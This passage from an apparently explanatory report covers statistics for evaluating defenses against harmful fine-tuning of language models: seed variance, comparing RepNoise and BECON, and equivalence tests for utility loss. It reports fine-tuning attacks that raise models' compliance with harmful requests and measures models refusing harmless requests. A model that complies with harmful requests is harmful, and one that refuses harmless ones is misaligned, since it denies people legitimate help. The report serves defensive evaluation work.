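which is larger than the difference of 6.8. The evidence that RepNoise is less consistent is stronger, since its scores ranged over 29 points and BECON's over 3. A developer who can harden only one model might prefer the more consistent defense even if the averages were equal. One who can harden several and test them all might prefer RepNoise, because its best run beat every BECON run.

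Nguyen and colleagues chose which settings to repeat after seeing the first results, and picked the two where RepNoise had its largest leads. The new seeds are a fair test of those settings, but the settings where BECON won still have only one seed each, so some of those wins could also be luck. Repeating a random selection of settings would have treated the two defenses equally. Varying the seed of the defensive training separately from the seed of the attack would also help show whether the variation in RepNoise's results comes from its training or from the attacks on it.

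Results also vary between runs of ordinary fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues made 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two open models, repeating each training run with five seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model complied with 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. A researcher who trained one model with a defense and one without could therefore see a 9-point gap even if the defense did nothing. A single run would still have been enough to show the study's broader finding, because training on the original datasets raised compliance well above the starting model's in every case.

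To see what more training runs would achieve, suppose that the hardened model in the 200-prompt example came from a method whose success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 6 points. The standard error for the method's average effect is then

one run, 200 prompts: √(3.2² + 6²) ≈ 6.8 points

one run, 2,000 prompts: √(1.0² + 6²) ≈ 6.1 points

five runs, 200 prompts: √(3.2² + 6² / 5) ≈ 4.2 points

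Using ten times as many prompts barely reduces the error, but adding four training runs reduces it by more than a third. In practice, the researcher has to estimate the 6-point spread between training runs from the runs themselves, so an interval based on only a few runs should extend more than 1.96 standard errors on each side.

A matched control has to be trained, so it also needs several runs to account for training variation, unlike the parent, which is one fixed checkpoint. Fraser and colleagues recognize that this is expensive and ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than single runs of five models. The better choice depends on the claim being tested. A single seed per run, as in *A Few Steps Further*, is reasonable for testing whether attacks generally succeed but gives weak evidence for ranking two defenses with similar scores.

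### No significant loss is not the same as no loss

A small test can miss a real loss of utility, so finding no statistically significant loss doesn't show that a defense leaves utility intact. In the comparison of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 answered about 232 of 250 harmless requests and Claude about 222. Beyer and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.12 for this difference, which is not significant by the usual standard of 0.05. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 9 percentage points, so the models could be equal, or o1 could refuse harmless requests much less often.

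To support a claim of equal utility, the researcher should choose an equivalence margin before the experiment, which is the smallest difference in utility that would matter. The researcher then runs two tests, each with a 5% error rate, to rule out a loss as large as the margin and a gain as large as the margin. In practice, the researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies within the margin.

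Suppose the margin is 3 points, the parent answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, and the hardened model answers 390. Only the parent is right on 30 questions, and only the hardened model is right on 20. The paired formula gives a loss of 2 points with a standard error of 1.4 points.

| | 500 questions | 5,000 questions, same proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | 2 points | 2 points |
| 95% interval | −0.8 to 4.8 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
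| Is the loss significant? | No | Yes |
| 90% interval | −0.3 to 4.3 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| Is utility equivalent within 3 points? | Not shown | Yes |

With 500 questions, the researcher can't claim that the defense reduced utility or that it preserved it. With 5,000, the researcher can claim both, because the loss is real but smaller than the margin.

The margin should be based on how large a loss users would tolerate. A loss of 3 points might be acceptable in a general chatbot but unacceptable in a model that checks drug doses. A researcher who chose the margin after seeing the results could easily pick one just wide enough to contain the interval.

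Narrow margins require large tests. If the two models are truly equal on average but disagree on a share d of the questions, the number needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a margin m is approximately

questions needed ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × d / m²

When the models disagree on 10% of questions, showing that they are equivalent within 3 points requires about 950 questions, and showing it within 1 point requires about 8,600. Many agent benchmarks are far smaller. AgentDojo has 97 tasks, so at the same rate of disagreement, a researcher could expect to show equivalence only within about 9 points.
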